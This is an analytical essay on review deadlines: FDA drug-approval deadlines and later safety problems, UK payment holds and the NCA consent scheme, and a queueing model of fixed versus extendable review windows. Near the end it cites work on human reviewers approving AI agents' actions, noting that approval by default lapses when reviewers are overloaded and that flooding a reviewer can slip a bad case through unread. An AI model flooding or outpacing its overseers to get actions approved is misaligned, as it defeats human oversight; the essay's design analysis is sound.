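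The FDA also disputed the data, saying its own records showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. In July, Carpenter conceded that the study had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but he said the agency's records were missing "a whole bunch". He put his raw data online with a 151-page memo. The corrected rates below come from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, and the extended rates come from Fierce Pharma.

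| Version | Approvals covered | Trouble among near-deadline drugs | Trouble among other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 1993–2004 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 1993–2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |
| Extended | 1993–2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The corrections cut the ratio from more than four to about three, and the newer data lowered it to about two. The gap between the groups stayed at ten or eleven percentage points throughout, so the finding still held, but the fourfold figure in the first press reports was too high.

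The 2012 study covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the year. For drugs approved near the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The finding that withdrawals were more common is therefore more reliable than the sevenfold estimate.

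### Whether hard cases simply take longer

Suppose the FDA approves straightforward drugs in month seven and spends all the available time on doubtful ones. Doubtful drugs would then be concentrated in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months would have more safety problems later, even if nobody had rushed and the deadline had not affected the quality of the reviews.

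Carpenter's group tried to rule this out by matching near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared them with drugs that had taken equally long to review before 1992, when there was no such deadline, and reported that the results supported their main finding. The second comparison is more persuasive, because a drug that is hard to judge should be just as hard without a deadline. Drugs approved just before the deadline also had more problems than those approved just after it. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs that took longest should have had the most.

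Neither comparison is conclusive. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that no study of this kind can eliminate differences the data do not record. They also left out drugs the FDA rejected, so they could not see how many doubtful applications it refused at the deadline.

FDA staff later reached a different conclusion from the first study. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016 the FDA had withdrawn 11 of them for safety reasons and added boxed warnings to 30. Neither approval close to the deadline nor the size of the clinical trials predicted either outcome.

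Priority drugs, however, were 3.51 times as likely to receive a new boxed warning. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports the FDA team's explanation that doctors accept more risk in treating serious diseases. The team concluded that reviewers could not have detected these problems in the data they had. If so, extra weeks of review would not have helped, because the problems appeared only after many more people had taken the drugs.

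The FDA study benefits from the agency's own records and a long follow-up. But its authors all worked for the agency, and one of them, Clark Nardinelli, had written the FDA's reply to Carpenter in 2008. With at most 41 affected drugs, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. It left out drugs submitted between 1993 and late 1997, when the FDA was adjusting to its first deadlines.

Nicholas Downing and others published a separate count in the medical journal *JAMA* in the same year. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that they followed 222 new medicines approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 32 percent had a later safety event, which they defined as a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Medicines approved near the deadline had these events at 1.9 times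 the rate of others. That ratio is close to Carpenter's extended figure, although the events are defined much more broadly and include only three withdrawals.

Downing's team also found that medicines reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. So easy cases seem to finish early, and some of the raw difference between near-deadline drugs and others probably reflects how hard they were to review. But the evidence from before 1992, and the lower rate of problems among drugs approved after the deadline, suggest that rushing also affects safety.

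Rushing to meet a deadline may do more damage to a drug's label than to the decision to approve it. FDA staff settle the label, including its doses and warnings, at the end of a review. A label that gives the wrong dose or omits a harmful interaction can make a good drug dangerous. In 2003 government inspectors reported that staff felt deadlines encouraged them to "rush to finalize drug labels". Carpenter's group also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often about drugs with deadlines than about drugs without them. The evidence that it consulted them least in the final two months was weaker, reaching statistical significance in only one of two models.

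Speeding up reviews doesn't necessarily make approved drugs less safe overall. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That law provided money for reviewers as well as setting deadlines, and staff in the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The extra reviewers may have made up for the shorter time on average, though the last few weeks before each deadline may still have been too busy.

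### December and the days before holidays

Reviewers also hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. The FDA gave 15 percent of its approvals in December and the other regulators gave 21 percent, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. The FDA also approved 45 percent more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

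None of these regulators had an official target for drug approvals by the end of the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a formal quota would have produced a September surge. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The Asian comparison is slightly imperfect because it includes Japan, which celebrates the new year on 1 January. Still, a shift in the timing of hard cases would not easily produce a peak before each country's own holiday. The economists think that officials were trying to finish pending reviews before the holidays.

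Cohen and colleagues found that, in both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than comparable drugs. In the American data, each December drug had about 10 percent more reported side effects when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

December's drugs did not seem to be harder cases. They were no more novel in chemistry or in how they worked, and they had not been under review for unusually long. The differences remained after adjusting for the disease, priority status and, in the American data, the number of people likely to use the drug.

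Their most useful check used the dates of 1,890 American applications to work out the month in which the FDA should have decided each one. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more side effects than other drugs. They would have had more if companies had timed their riskiest applications to fall due then, or if risky ones had fallen due then by chance. Only the drugs that the FDA actually approved in December had more side effects.

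These findings support Carpenter's explanation, though side-effect reports are a crude measure. Doctors, patients and companies send them in voluntarily or incompletely, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm. But it's hard to see why these errors would depend on how close to the deadline a drug was approved.

Cohen and her co-authors suggested that a regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous eleven months. Alternatively, it could hold approvals from busy periods for a second review, in early January for example, before the drugs go on sale. The monthly limit would delay safe drugs as readily as doubtful ones. A second review would catch more mistakes, but it would take up reviewers' time in January and might create another backlog. In a VoxEU article, the same economists argued for permanent spare capacity at regulators, mainly to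 cope with crises such as the pandemic. That would be more expensive but would address the shortage of time directly.

### What patients lost while they waited

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics commonly complained that the FDA approved useful drugs too late. Other countries often had new medicines first, a gap that critics called the drug lag. AIDS patients, who could die while an application awaited review, were among the groups that pressed for quicker reviews.

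BIO, which represents the companies that gain from quick approval, credits the fee programme with largely eliminating the drug lag, and says the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. The average review time did fall, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

If a disease kills 12,000 Americans a year and a drug would prevent one in ten of those deaths, or 100 a month, approving the drug 14 months sooner would save 1,400 people. By coincidence, 1,400 is also the low end of the estimate by Cohen and her colleagues of the lives lost each year to rushed December reviews in the United States and the European Union, which runs up to 9,000.

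Their estimate is also rough. They multiplied the 77 drugs approved in a typical December by the extra side-effect reports per drug, and assumed that 7.6 percent of those reports involved deaths. This counts every such death as caused by the drug, but leaves out unreported side effects. They did not count the patients the same drugs helped, and they say they cannot tell whether the rush did more harm than good. If regulators are too cautious the rest of the year, a careless December might bring some good drugs to patients sooner.

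A patient who dies from a drug's side effect may appear in a safety database, but one who dies waiting for an unapproved drug appears only in the ordinary death figures. Someone who relied only on the databases would therefore conclude that slower review was always safer. Regulators nearing a deadline, however, face pressure to approve, because a late decision is obvious at once and companies and patients complain about a refusal immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to emerge.

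Some patients' groups became unhappy with the bargain. Carpenter's 2012 study quotes an AIDS advocate who regretted that activists and officials had "unleash[ed] drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market". The advocate's main complaint was the weak evidence that the drugs worked, which a longer review would not have fixed.

### Less evidence or less time

The FDA can speed up a drug's approval by asking for less evidence as well as by reviewing the evidence faster. Since 1992 it has granted some drugs accelerated approval based on an early sign that they work, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two drugs that lost their approval. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew that approval in 2011, after a further trial failed to show that women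 lived longer. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 and withdrew the approval in 2023.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a new warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study did not compare them with cancer drugs that had the usual trials, so it cannot show how many of these problems resulted from the more limited evidence.

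These cases add little to the argument about deadlines, because with two more months reviewers would still have had the same trials to read. More time helps when the answer is already in the file or the company can supply it before the deadline. To detect a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, officials would need a larger trial or good monitoring after approval.

### Shorter reviews since 2025

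The FDA is also trying to save time through a pilot under its commitments for 2023 to 2027. A company seeking a new use for a drug can send most of its application about two months before it sends the final study reports. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA PDUFA VII Goals Letter (FY 2023-2027)* explains that the official review period starts only with the second part, and that the FDA then aims to decide at least a month before the usual six-month date. Part of the time saved therefore comes from reviewers reading earlier instead of reading less.

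In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company that receives one can expect a decision within one or two months of its final submission instead of the usual ten to twelve. The company must submit much of the file beforehand, and a team of senior specialists discusses the application. The agency kept the right to take longer if the data are insufficient, the main trial's results are ambiguous or the review is unusually complex.

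Unlike the ordinary target date, the voucher therefore lets reviewers extend a review because of their own doubts. They may need to do so often, since one month leaves little time to discover that a result is ambiguous. Whether they do will depend partly on how the agency's leaders respond when reviewers miss a target that the leaders have publicly promised to meet.

The FDA also cut about 3,500 posts in April 2025, more than one in six, and lost senior staff who decided on drug safety and approval, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Short-staffed reviewers at the White House took longer to review rules, but the FDA's drug reviewers have target dates. The proposed fee programme for 2028 to 2032 would keep the ten-month and six-month goals, according to HMP Global Learning Network. If staff numbers stay low, the agency will have to miss more of those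 dates, temporarily turn down more applications, or approve drugs after a less thorough review.

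## Holds on suspicious payments

The FDA approves a few dozen new drugs a year and can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. British banks send millions of payments, mostly without anyone reading them, and money that reaches a fraudster is hard to get back. In 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, reviewed 35 of them and found that fraudsters usually move the proceeds through two or three "mule" accounts, whose owners let criminals use them, before taking the money out. By then they have split it into smaller sums that are harder to trace, according to *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026).

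UK law lets firms hold payments on suspicion. If a bank suspects that someone is deceiving the customer who ordered a payment, it may itself delay the payment. If it suspects that the customer's money comes from crime, it can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent to move the money, and the agency can then freeze the transaction.

### Up to four business days

A British bank normally must deliver a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after the customer orders it. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed banks up to three more days for a suspicious payment, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). The extension applies to sterling payments within the UK, but not to card purchases.

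Suppose a fraudster posing as a builder emails Alan Pryce new bank details, and on a Monday Pryce orders a payment of £18,000 to the false account. His bank may hold the payment until the end of Friday, but only if it establishes by the end of Tuesday reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than Pryce has acted dishonestly. By the end of Tuesday the bank must also tell Pryce that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from him. It should withhold this information only if it comes to suspect that Pryce is part of the fraud, or if telling him would be unlawful.

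According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), reasonable grounds need an objective factual basis rather than speculation, but the bank does not have to know that fraud has taken place. An unusual payment only justifies looking further, since many customers have good reasons for spending erratically.

The FCA's draft had listed risk factors that might justify a delay. Most firms that commented wanted to change or remove the list, partly because it might push banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others supported it as a protection for ordinary payments. The FCA dropped the list. Banks can now respond faster to new kinds of fraud, but a customer who thinks a delay was unjustified has less guidance to judge it by.

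The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others who might know more, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and it must send the money as soon as it is satisfied. A heavy workload therefore does not justify a delay, although a busy fraud team will presumably use more of the four days on each payment it holds. The power also gives the bank no new right to refuse a payment. If the bank still has only its original suspicion when the four days end, it must decide under the ordinary rules whether to pay.

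Some victims trust the fraudster, and if their bank refuses a payment, they may make it through another bank. Firms asked whether they could use the delay to talk customers out of paying, and the FCA confirmed that the rules do not prevent this. For Pryce, the wait then works partly like the delays Grossmann examined, because it gives him time to change his mind.

During the delay, Pryce's £18,000 stays in his account and earns interest, but he cannot spend it. If the builder's details were genuine and the builder charges him for paying late, the bank must cover the charge. It would owe him nothing for a missed investment. Letting a fraudulent payment through can cost the bank far more, because since 7 October 2024 a separate rule has required banks to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud. Banks therefore have a financial reason to delay too often, and the main restraint on them is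 a general FCA duty to treat customers well.

Delays can also cause confusion when a customer pays a shop through another company's app. The shop may assume that the payment has failed and withhold the goods, then receive the money days later. The app cannot cancel the order in the meantime, and AI agents paying on a customer's behalf would probably have the same problem. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that it had no power to change the rules on cancellation.

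The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length, and whether they eventually made or refused the payment. It planned to gather this information through its ordinary supervision before consulting on a permanent system, although some firms had asked for compulsory monitoring from the start. It does not seem to have published any results, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the delayed payments were fraudulent.

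### Seven working days, then thirty-one

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a firm that moves money it suspects is criminal may commit a money laundering offence, with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. The Act protects a firm that reports its suspicion and gets consent before it goes ahead. The NCA's UK Financial Intelligence Unit handles requests for consent, which it calls defences against money laundering.

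Suppose Petra Lowe asks her bank on Monday 3 March 2025 to send £60,000 to the seller of a café. The bank suspects the money comes from a fraud and asks the agency for consent the same day. Section 335 of the Act gives the agency seven working days to answer, and if it doesn't reply in that time, the bank may make the payment. If the agency refuses consent, a 31-day freeze begins, during which investigators can ask a court for an order over the money.

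Since 2017, section 336A has let a judge extend the freeze by up to 31 days at a time and 186 days in total. The judge must be satisfied that investigators are working diligently and quickly, that they need more time, and that an extension is reasonable. The table shows how Lowe's case would run if the refusal arrived on the last possible day and a judge granted every extension.

| Stage | Length | Last day | If nobody acts in time |
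|---|---|---|---|
| The agency considers the request | 7 working days | 12 March 2025 | The bank may pay |
| Freeze after a refusal | 31 days | 11 April 2025 | The bank may pay |
| Extensions by a judge | Up to 186 days | 14 October 2025 | The bank may pay |

Lowe could wait up to 225 days. Still, on paper, the scheme limits the reviewer more than most do. The agency can start the freeze itself but needs a judge to extend it, whereas the European Commission can stop its merger clock itself. The agency's silence also protects the bank more firmly than the end of an American merger waiting period protects the merging companies. If the agency doesn't respond about Lowe's £60,000, the bank has a defence even if the money turns out to be criminal, although the police can still pursue Lowe.

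### Who asks, and what happens next

Firms sent the National Crime Agency 866,616 reports of suspicious activity in the year to March 2025, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Of these, 57,666 asked for consent, or about 230 every working day. These figures cover reports made through the agency's new online portal, which received 98 percent of the total.

| Type of business | Reports | Requests for consent | Share |
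|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5% |
| Electronic money and payment firms | 141,457 | 9,723 | 7% |
| Bookmakers | 2,031 | 599 | 29% |
| Estate and letting agents | 890 | 454 | 51% |
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 59% |
| Dealers in high-value goods | 336 | 265 | 79% |

Banks probably make most of their reports after the money has moved, when it is too late to hold the payment. A solicitor or a car dealer is more likely to become suspicious just before a sale, and then needs an answer before completing it.

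The agency's average decision time fell from 3.11 to 2.8 days, according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026), so most firms do not wait the full seven working days. Investigators applied for only 151 extensions of the freeze, twice as many as the year before, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports that the authorities used the scheme to deny suspected criminals £382.6 million in 2024–25, up 59 percent, while requests rose by 1 percent. It also lists 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints, or one for every 28 requests for consent if all of them came from such requests. The other requests were not necessarily false alarms, since investigators may have lacked the evidence or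 the staff to act.

The National Crime Agency's annexes do not give the number of refusals, but its *SARs Annual Report 2024* reports that refusals where nobody had been investigating the customer before rose 61 percent in 2023–24. The agency credited better reports and its own better targeting. These refusals are the best evidence for the scheme, because police might otherwise never have heard of the money. But the value denied fell that year from £272.6 million to £240.1 million, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*, so the rise in these refusals did not mean more money was stopped.

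The annexes also give no staff numbers for the unit that answers the requests. A refusal achieves little unless investigators can take up the case before the freeze ends, so their capacity matters too. The Paypers attributes part of the 2024–25 total to enforcement agencies' extra capacity, including nearly 400 more staff. In September 2026 the government promised 500 new officers as part of a £500 million plan, according to the Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026).

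### Too many reports

Firms often report customers mainly to protect themselves, which lawyers call defensive reporting. Mondaq's *WIRE debates Law Commission proposals on suspicious activity reporting* attributes this to the low threshold for suspicion, confusion about what the word means, the personal criminal liability that people who report face, and rules that cover money from any crime, however minor.

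The courts have held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the money is criminal. An employee risks prosecution by failing to report a guilty customer but loses only a little time by reporting an innocent one. Solicitors complained that they had to report breaches of planning law or copyright licences they came across in large commercial deals, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission rejects lawyers’ plea to narrow AML reporting*.

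The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examined the scheme at the Home Office's request. It warned in *Anti-money laundering* that enforcement agencies were struggling with low-quality reports and that criminals "could be slipping through the net". The rule of silent consent makes this worse, because a request that nobody reads succeeds after seven working days. Even so, government analysts linked the reports to 36 percent of the value of assets denied to criminals in the year to March 2023.

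In its final report, the Law Commission (2019) recommended keeping both the consent scheme and the rule that covers all crimes. It hoped that official guidance, a standard form and an advisory board would improve suspicious activity reports. It also wanted the board to study whether to raise the threshold to "reasonable grounds to suspect". The law firm Mayer Brown objected in *UK money laundering and the future of SARs* that this left the problem of defensive reporting to a board that did not yet exist and a minister.

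The UK government took nearly five years to answer in full. According to its *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024), it set up an advisory group in 2021 but rejected a legal duty to issue guidance because regulators could write their own for each sector. It kept the rule on all crimes so that reporting would stay simple and law enforcement would sort the reports. It also rejected a review of the threshold, citing mixed views and other measures that would cut low-quality requests.

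Eight months later, the government's own payment regulations adopted "reasonable grounds to suspect" as the test for delaying a transfer like Pryce's. A request for consent holds up the customer's money as well as passing on information, which weakens the case for giving reports a lower threshold. Lowe's bank can therefore stop her payment on a weaker suspicion than Pryce's bank needs.

Requests for consent rose by 80 percent between 2018–19 and 2019–20 and peaked at about 105,000 in 2020–21. The government responded mainly by exempting small sums. In January 2023 it raised the limit below which a bank can process a customer's transactions without consent from £250 to £1,000, and a law passed that autumn created further exemptions. By 2024–25 requests were 45 percent below the peak. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since the peak came during the pandemic, but the exemptions spare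 the agency work that guidance alone might not have removed. The limit rose again, to £3,000, in July 2025.

Criminals can also learn from exemptions which sums will go through without a hold, and mule networks already split their money into small payments. The bank must still report its suspicion, so the agency may learn about the payment, but it loses the chance to stop it. Officials also want better reports, and the National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* sets the goal of a system "focused on threat more than compliance".

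### Customers without their money

Pryce's bank has to explain its delay to him, but Lowe's bank may commit the offence of tipping off if it tells her that it has reported her. The secrecy is justified because a real launderer, if warned, could hide the money or destroy evidence. But an innocent customer who does not know what the bank suspects has little chance to produce the contract or tax return that would settle the matter.

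The Law Commission wanted banks to be able to hold only the suspicious part of an account, and the government largely accepted this in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If Lowe's bank suspects only £5,000 of her £60,000, it can hold that sum and let her use the rest.

The government rejected another proposal, to let a judge who extends a freeze release money for reasonable living expenses. It accepted that a freeze could last a long time, but was unsure how much extra work the change would create for banks and courts. There were only 151 applications for extensions in 2024–25, so the burden on judges would have been small. But the proposal would have helped customers only once a case reached a judge. In Lowe's case, that could be almost six weeks after she tried to pay for the café, long enough to miss a month's rent.

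## A worked comparison of fixed and extendable delays

A British bank can hold one doubtful payment without delaying the rest, and an American merger agency can do the same with one doubtful deal. With a fixed delay, every case has to wait as long as the hardest one needs. Mergers are a good place to compare fixed and extendable delays because the agencies publish how many waiting periods they extend.

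### The cost of waiting

Suppose a reviewer receives N cases. Most wait a short time d, but the reviewer extends a share q of them, and those wait a longer time D in all. The total delay is

N × [(1 − q) × d + q × D]

If every case waits the longer time, the total is N × D.

In fiscal 2025 the FTC and DOJ could have extended the waiting period for 1,944 deals and did so for 41. Let d be the statutory 30 days and D be 300 days, about the length of a publicly announced investigation in Akin's figures for early 2026. Then the other 1,903 deals wait 30 days and the 41 extended deals wait 300, for a total of 69,390 deal-days, where a deal-day is one deal waiting for one day.

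| Rule | Total deal-days | Average wait | Time to examine a doubtful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every deal waits 30 days | 58,320 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Every deal waits 35.7 days | 69,390 | 35.7 days | 35.7 days |
| 41 deals wait 300 days, the rest 30 | 69,390 | 35.7 days | 300 days |
| Every deal waits 300 days | 583,200 | 300 days | 300 days |

Making every deal wait 300 days causes more than eight times as much total delay as extending the wait for only 41 deals. The two middle rows have the same total delay, but the fixed window gives each deal less than six extra days, while the extendable clock gives 270 extra days to each of the 41 deals that staff have doubts about.

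The totals are rough. They exclude early terminations and refilings, and a day's delay counts the same for a $100 million deal as for a $10 billion one. The agencies extend the waiting period more often for large deals, so weighting the delays by deal value would narrow the gap.

### What the first look misses

The saving depends on the first look, because a harmful deal that gets past it closes after 30 days. Nobody knows how many do. Commissioner Wilson's estimate implies that about 5 percent of deals were not benign. If all of those were harmful, there were 97 harmful deals in fiscal 2025, and the first look missed at least 56 of them, since only 41 deals were extended.

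Holding every deal for 300 days would add 513,810 deal-days. If that caught all 56, the added delay for each one caught would equal holding 34 harmless deals for an extra nine months. Deals in fiscal 2025 were worth $2.5 trillion in total, or about $1.3 billion each on average. If a year's delay cost 1 percent of a deal's price, which is only a guess, those 34 delays would cost about $320 million. A merger that raised prices by 5 percent in a market worth $1 billion a year would cost customers that much in about six and a half years. So delay costs alone do not rule out a 300-day wait for every deal.

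Agency capacity probably limits how many harmful deals are caught, because a 300-day wait doesn't help unless someone reviews the filing. If the agencies matched their recent peak of 66 Second Requests, they would catch at most 25 more harmful deals, and each would cost as much as holding 76 harmless deals for nine months.

A better first look would run into the same limit. If it flagged 80 percent of the harmful deals and 5 percent of the harmless ones, it would flag 78 harmful deals and 92 harmless ones, four times as many as the agencies extended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers software that writes code, warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most cases are harmless.

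The agencies could estimate how many harmful deals they miss by extending a few unflagged ones at random. Extending 1 percent of the 1,903 unflagged deals, or 19 deals, would add 5,130 deal-days, an increase of 7 percent. But if 56 of the 1,903 were harmful, the agencies would have only a 43 percent chance of finding even one of them in a year, so a usable estimate would take many years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for supervising groups of AI programs, suggests a quicker test: adding known bad cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. That would suit payments better than mergers, because staff phone customers and rivals about a merger, and it is hard to invent one those people would believe in.

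### A reviewer close to capacity

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the first look always happens on time. Suppose one officer can review 10 cases a day on average, and that λ (lambda) cases arrive each day. The chance that a case is still unreviewed two days after it arrives is

e^(−2 × (10 − λ))

where e is about 2.718 and 10 − λ is the officer's spare capacity. With 8 arrivals a day he has room for two more, so the exponent is −4 and the chance is 2 percent.

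| Arrivals per day | Still unreviewed after two days | Average time to finish a case | Window needed to finish 98% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | Half a day | 2 days |
| 9 | 14% | 1 day | 4 days |
| 9.5 | 37% | 2 days | 8 days |
| 9.9 | 82% | 10 days | 39 days |

Between the first row and the last, the officer's workload rises by less than a quarter, but the average time rises twentyfold. A two-day window that worked well at 8 cases a day fails at 9.9, with the same rule and staff.

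If silence means approval, though, an officer can do much better than the last row by dropping files whose time has run out. If he drops any case he has not started within two days, only about 4 percent would go through unread at 9.9 arrivals a day, because his queue stays short when he spends no time on cases already approved by default.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that the officer takes them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with most reviews short and a few long. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses the same kind of queue for human reviewers and allows several to work at once. Ten officers who each finish one case a day have the same total capacity as the single officer, but each review takes a day on average. About 14 percent of cases would therefore still be unfinished after two days, even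 if every review started immediately.

Real arrivals also bunch together, as merger filings did in 2021, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts. The model assumes that the officer never tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption for people who approve the actions of AI programs. In the paper's model, each extra case wears down the reviewer's attention, so beyond some point, sending a reviewer more cases makes the outcome less safe. That result comes from modelling, not from observing people at work.

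### More cases than the officer can read

If more than 10 cases arrive a day, no fixed window is long enough for the officer to read them all. With 11 a day, the backlog grows by about one case a day. After 300 days it holds about 300 cases, and a new case waits about a month.

With a fixed two-day window and approval by default, about 10 percent of cases go through unread, and nobody waits longer than about two days. If the officer can extend the window for lack of time, he reads every case, but the wait grows for as long as arrivals stay above 10. Neither rule gives him more reading time, so he can read every case without a growing wait only if he spends less time on some cases or receives fewer of them.

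Triage reduces the time per case. Suppose a quick look takes a tenth as long as a full review. With 20 arrivals a day, quick looks would fill a fifth of the officer's day and leave time for 8 full reviews, or 40 percent of the cases. With 50 arrivals, he could fully review 5, or 10 percent. With 100, quick looks would fill the whole day. In practice he would have to stay below these limits, because otherwise the quick looks themselves would form a queue.

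He could also refuse cases unread. *SARC* requires this when no reviewer can answer while the action can still be undone, since approval by default would remove the human check whenever reviewers were busy. But refused applicants reapply. If 12 new cases arrive each day and none of the refused ones return, the officer must refuse 2 a day. If half return, he must refuse 4, and if nine in ten return, he must refuse 20.

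Waiting can reduce new filings if applicants need one answer before they can file again. Imagine 20 companies that each file a new case one day after the officer clears their last one. If he answered instantly, they would file 20 cases a day. If he can clear only ten a day, a queue builds until each company waits about a day for an answer, and together they then file only ten a day. The backlog settles at about ten cases. If every company can file as many cases as it likes at once, the backlog has no such limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system must add delay, pause low-priority programs or add reviewers. Added delay will work only if it holds up the next request as well as the current one.

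Hiring more reviewers works less well when the workload compounds. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI has made submissions easier to write. If submissions grow 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years, and doubling it again postpones it by only another 2.6. Annual merger filings have only a little more than doubled since 1979, with large swings in between, so extra staff for the peaks could work in merger control. Patents may be different, since Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

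Naito argues that an overloaded office rations its attention whatever its rules, either openly or by reading less carefully. For example, when patent examiners get a promotion that cuts the hours they have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Naito would rather cap the total hours an office's reviewers work on cases, at a level such as 100 a week, and let unfinished files wait. This protects the quality of each review, but applicants' waits still grow without limit if work keeps arriving faster than the office can review it.

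### Reviewers who pay nothing for delay

Posner and Gersen argue that timing rules should reduce agency problems, in which people acting for others pursue their own interests, and correct failures of deliberation. A maximum wait mainly helps with agency problems, and a minimum wait with failures of deliberation.

Extending a merger review by another 270 days is worthwhile if the chance that the merger is harmful, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm done by the delay. If missing a harmful merger does as much harm as 34 such delays, the staff should extend the review of any merger with more than a 1 in 34 chance of being harmful. But officials who would take the blame for missing a harmful merger, and who lose nothing by delay, have a reason to extend even when the chance is 1 in 1,000.

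Reviewers hold back from extending a waiting period mostly because an extension brings them more work. Staff must get through the mass of documents that a Second Request produces in 30 days, so they send few. The White House's regulatory reviewers can leave a draft rule on their list without doing anything, so their power is easier to overuse.

Sant'Ambrogio (2012) treats agency delay as a conflict between an agency and the Congress that passed its statute, as well as between the agency and the people waiting. On this view, courts should ask whether the agency's motive for its timetable fits the authority Congress gave it. Congress can also act in advance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes its options, from nonbinding time frames to hard deadlines with penalties for agencies that miss them.

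Congress likes deadlines because it usually knows less about the subject than the agency does. According to Gersen and O'Connell, it can rarely dictate the content of a decision but can always set a deadline for it. They also found that many judges excuse an agency with a statutory deadline from procedures it would otherwise have to follow, and that some examine its decision less closely. A deadline can therefore weaken the outside check on a decision as well as the agency's own review.

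*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a formal model of a regulator under a deadline. The regulator watches evidence about a product accumulate and approves the product once the evidence passes a threshold. A reward for meeting the deadline lowers that threshold, which jumps back up when the deadline passes. Every product that would have passed the higher threshold still passes, along with some that should not, so approvals come faster and more of them are mistakes.

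In the simulations, raising the reward had almost no effect on mistakes when the reward was small or already large, but in between, a slight increase made mistakes rise steeply. A legislature that tried a small reward and saw no harm could therefore do a lot of damage by increasing it. The model includes only the regulator, not applicants and legislators who adjust to what the regulator does.

### Applicants who know the rule

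A fixed window with approval by default limits how long the reviewer can delay, but it rewards an applicant who can use up the reviewer's time. The officer in the earlier example receives 8 cases a day, can read 10 a day, and has a two-day window. If an applicant with one bad case also filed 12 harmless ones a day, arrivals would rise to 20 a day, and the bad case would have about an even chance of being approved unread.

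If the officer could extend for lack of time, the flood would not get the bad case through, but it would add about 10 cases a day to the backlog. After ten days every applicant would be waiting ten days, including rivals of the applicant who caused the flood. Extending on suspicion avoids this problem only if the officer can still look at each case briefly.

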